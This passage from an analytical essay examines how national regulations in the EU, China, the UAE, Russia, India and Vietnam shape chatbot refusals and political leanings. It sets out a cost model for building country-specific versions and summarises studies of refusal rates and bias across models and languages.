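The last condition matters most for refusals. Siegmann and Anderljung explain that a rule can force "early forking", where a company has to change a basic feature early in development and then maintain two sets of technology. A rule about training data could force this, but a rule about what a finished chatbot may say usually doesn't, because the developer can add the refusal near the end of training or in a filter.

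They expected a de facto effect for some high-risk products, such as medical devices, and for duties such as risk management and record-keeping. They thought such an effect was unlikely for the Act's prohibitions and for much of the Digital Services Act. These predictions predate ChatGPT and the final AI Act, so they don't directly cover the nudification ban, but they are a good reason not to expect every European restriction on output to spread.

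Siegmann and Anderljung also thought China would struggle to produce a de facto "Beijing effect", because companies often already make products specifically for the Chinese market. They allowed for two exceptions: exports by Chinese firms, and governments that share the Communist Party's regulatory aims. Chinese open-weight models are now a clear example of the first exception.

### When does a separate version pay?

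Consider a developer that has decided to obey a strict country's rule and stay in its market. Let *R* be its revenue from everywhere else, *s* the share of that revenue it would lose by applying the strict policy there too, and *D* the cost of a separate version. One worldwide policy is cheaper when

*s* × *R* < *D*

Take an invented developer that earns $400 million a year outside the strict country and would lose 2% of it, or $8 million, if it refused the same requests everywhere. Its choice depends on how it would make the separate version:

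| Method | Annual cost of a separate version | Revenue lost under one strict policy | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained model | $20 million | $8 million | One worldwide policy |
| Filter by location | $1 million | $8 million | Separate versions |

The developer would accept losing up to 5% of its foreign revenue ($20 million of $400 million) before paying for a second model, but only 0.25% ($1 million of $400 million) before installing a filter. With a filter this cheap, a worldwide policy makes sense only if hardly anyone abroad minds the extra refusals. Separate versions also become more worthwhile as foreign revenue grows. At $4 billion, a 2% loss is $80 million, which is more than the $20 million cost of a separately trained model.

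A worldwide policy becomes less attractive as more countries adopt rules of their own. If ten countries each ban a different 1% of requests, a developer with one policy has to refuse 10% of requests everywhere. With location filters, a user in any of those countries is refused only 1% of requests. A worldwide policy also can't comply with both one country's ban on answering a question and another country's requirement to answer it.

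Filtering by location has drawbacks that the table leaves out. Users can disguise their location, so a single strict policy is safer if a regulator punishes every leak. Journalists can compare the versions and embarrass the company. The developer of an open-weight model can't filter by location because it doesn't control where people run their copies. It has to publish two models or give everyone the same one.

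### ChatGPT for different governments

OpenAI plans to adapt its products to different countries. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum, and the company says it is exploring similar projects elsewhere.

The United Arab Emirates is a harder case because it restricts political speech. Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working with G42, an Emirati company, on a version of ChatGPT for the Emirati government. This version would use the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. OpenAI would adapt an existing model through post-training because training a new one from scratch would cost too much.

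The public in the UAE would still get the global ChatGPT, with restrictions only where Emirati law prohibits content. OpenAI promises to tell users, in each reply, what type of information it has removed for legal reasons and why. It also says that localisation may change the language or tone of an answer but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If OpenAI keeps these promises, users should see explicit refusals or labelled omissions instead of evasive answers and answers that repeat the government's position.

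Both promises apply to products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, so they may not cover the government's version. A person who worked on the project told Albergotti that the UAE hopes its chatbot will follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI could therefore give the public an open notice and give officials in the same country an answer that follows the state's line. These were plans in February 2026, and nobody has published an audit of either version.

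### Refusals about political figures

Models' refusals already vary by country and language. Noels and colleagues gave 14 models from late 2024 the prompt "tell me about" for each of 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages. The models refused only 3.3% of the time overall, but some models refused far more often in particular languages.

The two Russian models, Sberbank's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT, had very high refusal rates in Russian. They also refused most often when the person asked about was born in Russia. Many of their refusals were canned text, which suggests a service filter. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, the former US president's son, YandexGPT replied that many websites had information on the subject and linked to a search page.

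Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese than in other languages, although neither developer needs a Chinese licence for its ordinary service. Qwen and the French model Mistral refused most often in Arabic, which the laws of their developers' countries do not easily explain either. The cause may instead be weaker knowledge or less reliable writing in some languages.

YandexGPT often refused in Russian, and weak Russian can't explain that. It also refused often in Spanish, which it did not officially support at the time. Weak Spanish seems a more likely reason for those refusals than a Russian wish to censor Spanish speakers.

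Comparing refusals by birthplace gives clearer evidence of national groups, but with exceptions. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others, but Baidu's Wenxiaoyan, which serves mainly Chinese users, did not. It answered most questions about Chinese figures but often left out facts that most other models mentioned. The finding about omissions is shaky, because the models agreed on what a complete answer should mention for only nine of the 57 Chinese figures.

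Western models also differed from one another. Gemini, with its default filters on, refused the most, followed by Mistral. Gemini's refusals were most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. No government had told Google to block discussion of American politicians, so a model's extra caution about its own country doesn't have to come from a speech law.

### Judgements of political figures

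A model that answers a question about a person can still portray that person favourably or unfavourably. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 19 models' descriptions of 3,991 people. Each model first described a person without being told the purpose of the test. In a new conversation, the same model then rated how positively the description portrayed the person, on a five-point scale.

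The main difference among the results ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism and accounted for 54.7% of the variation. Answers in English, French and Spanish were closer to the progressive end, and answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian were closer to the nationalist end. Jais, from the UAE, and Silma, from Saudi Arabia, were the furthest towards conservative nationalism. Gemini and Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, were near the progressive end.

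American models in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists higher than Chinese models did in Chinese. The people the Chinese models rated higher were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison changes both the developer's country and the language, so it probably overstates the effect of either one.

Models from the same country also disagreed. Gemini was more favourable to people associated with inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's Grok preferred those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. In China, Alibaba's Qwen was more sympathetic to the United States and Europe than Baidu's Wenxiaoyan was, and Wenxiaoyan leaned more towards China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Alibaba was aiming at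 international customers and Baidu was aiming at Chinese ones.

These judgements complement the refusal rates, because both studies draw on largely the same collection of replies. Noels and colleagues counted the refusals, while Buyl and colleagues discarded them because a refusal contains no description to judge. If a model refuses to discuss dissidents but praises officials, the refusals appear only in the first study and the praise only in the second, so both are needed to see the whole pattern.

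The ratings are also partly subjective. Each model graded its own text, so two models could write the same description and score it differently. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify what caused the differences.

### Taking sides between countries

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) reports a smaller experiment on when such preferences appear during training. Bladon and Bent compared seven small open-weight models with their versions from before post-training. They described incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They then swapped the countries and reversed the question to cancel out any habit of choosing the first answer.

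A score of zero means no preference for or against China. A score of +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. These are the English-language results for the four Chinese models:

| Model | Developer | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
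| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Post-training moved every Chinese model except Yi towards China and all three Western models away from it. If the direction of each change were random, at least six of the seven models would fit this pattern or its reverse one time in eight. A test that also uses the size of the changes puts that probability at 3.2%. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, so sharing a regulator did not give the four Chinese models the same view.

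On average, Qwen's preference was about as large in routine disputes, such as those over borders or trade, as in politically charged ones, although it was strongest on sovereignty. A developer training a model only to avoid the risks in China's standard would have no obvious reason to make it side with China in a routine trade dispute. The preference might be deliberate or a side effect of training for helpfulness and caution. The scenarios leave out Taiwan and Tiananmen, where regulation should matter most.

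The experiment doesn't rule out training text as a cause. A model may learn a preference from that text but not show it in a multiple-choice test until post-training teaches it to answer questions. Waight and colleagues had already shown that adding state media to the training text could make a model more favourable to China, even with the same ordinary post-training.

Language also mattered, since Mistral preferred France only when Bladon and Bent asked in French. But in English it gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 9%, so its English score is a poor measure of what it would normally say.

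*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that models favoured particular countries' versions of disputed historical events, and that simple instructions to avoid bias had little effect. *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts* (Zhang, 2025), a much smaller comparison, found that Chinese and American chatbots differed on some questions but not others. Three Chinese chatbots refused to say how many people died in the Tiananmen crackdown, while ChatGPT and Claude gave estimates. But when asked how the Communist Party had improved living standards, all five credited it with real gains.

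Models can also differ because their developers reject another state's influence. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers filtered Russian propaganda out of its training data. They blocked known sources of disinformation and removed Russian-language text on certain topics because Russian law suppresses alternative views of them. This model and a Russian one would learn different accounts of the same events, even though no rule about refusals was involved.

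### Rules in Russia, India and Vietnam

Russia's first comprehensive law on large AI models took effect on 1 September 2026. According to *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026), it offers developers state support and possibly protected markets in return for Russian ownership, local data storage, and conformity with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

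The values requirement applies to models whose developers want official "national" or "sovereign" status. LINUX.ORG.RU's *Госдума России приняла закон* (2026) notes that the check covers the model's weights and that the government still has to write many of the detailed rules. The law will apply in full only from March 2027. The requirement's effect will depend on how many customers have to use an approved model. If few do, the status is closer to a condition for government contracts than to China's licence.

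Russia dropped an earlier proposal to ban foreign models. Kodachigov (2026) reports in the Izvestia article *В России отказались от запрета зарубежных нейросетей* that businesses remain free to choose their technology outside sensitive areas. Foreign systems already in use in those areas can stay until 2032 if all the data remains in Russia. OpenAI doesn't officially offer ChatGPT in Russia, so the law gives it little reason to change what ChatGPT refuses.

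The law can't explain the high refusal rates of GigaChat and YandexGPT, because the researchers collected those replies about 20 months before it passed. Older content rules and informal pressure may have contributed. Kuteynikov and Popovets point out that Russia's main AI developers depend on the state for licences, contracts and goodwill. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad. Here's what it's really selling* (2026) describes how Russia now hopes to sell its approach to other governments. If those governments buy Russian models or copy the law, the law's influence could spread without any Western company changing a product.

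A government can put political pressure on a foreign AI developer without a detailed law, as India did with Google. In February 2024, a minister accused Google of breaking Indian rules after Gemini discussed whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem. The government then told companies to get permission before releasing unreliable AI models, but withdrew that demand within weeks. Google also extended its election restriction to India, but it had first announced that restriction for American voters, so Indian pressure was probably not the only reason.

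Vietnam's AI law took effect in March 2026 and mainly sorts systems by risk. The country had already banned anti-state propaganda online, which gives developers a reason to be careful about political answers. We have very little evidence on whether foreign developers have changed what their models refuse there. To find out, an auditor would need to compare replies inside and outside Vietnam, in Vietnamese and English, before and after the law.

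### From different rules to different values

Some people fear that national rules will give all of a country's models the same values, and that those values will differ from those of models elsewhere. This can happen only if countries have different rules, companies comply with them, compliance changes the model as well as the service, and a change in what a model refuses amounts to a change in its values.

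The rules differ on political speech. China bans content that harms the nation's image, the EU has no comparable ban on criticising governments, and US purchasing rules discourage one-sided political answers. The rules are much closer on child sexual abuse and help with violence. Even where they differ, the wording may be too vague to impose one set of values. Two developers following Russia's "traditional values" rule could produce models that answer quite differently until officials explain how they will test for those values.

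Companies mostly comply when they would otherwise lose access to a market, but they interpret the rules differently. They may also leave the market or resist the demands. Anthropic kept two restrictions that the Pentagon wanted removed, and xAI sold image tools in Europe with far weaker safeguards than its rivals'.

Whether compliance changes the model depends on how the state tests it. China's content test doesn't count filters, so developers have to change the model. Some preferences learned in training are hard to remove with an instruction. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, between 44% and 64% of its preference for China remained, depending on the form of the question. A location filter, by contrast, leaves the model unchanged. The canned refusals from GigaChat and YandexGPT probably also came from outside the models, and ChatGPT's planned restrictions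 for the Emirati public could work the same way.

Inferring a model's values from its refusals is the weakest step. Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others, while Wenxiaoyan showed no such pattern. Yet in the judgements they did give in Chinese, Wenxiaoyan leaned more towards China and Russia than Qwen did. Ranking the two models' political leanings by their refusals about Chinese figures would therefore probably put them in the wrong order.

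Refusal training might still change a model's values by accident. Bladon and Bent suggest that adjusting when a model refuses could shift its preferences between countries, but they could not separate this effect from those of other parts of post-training. Their results do show that models can differ in values while refusing almost nothing. When the seven models could explain their reasoning before choosing a country, each made a choice at least 97% of the time.
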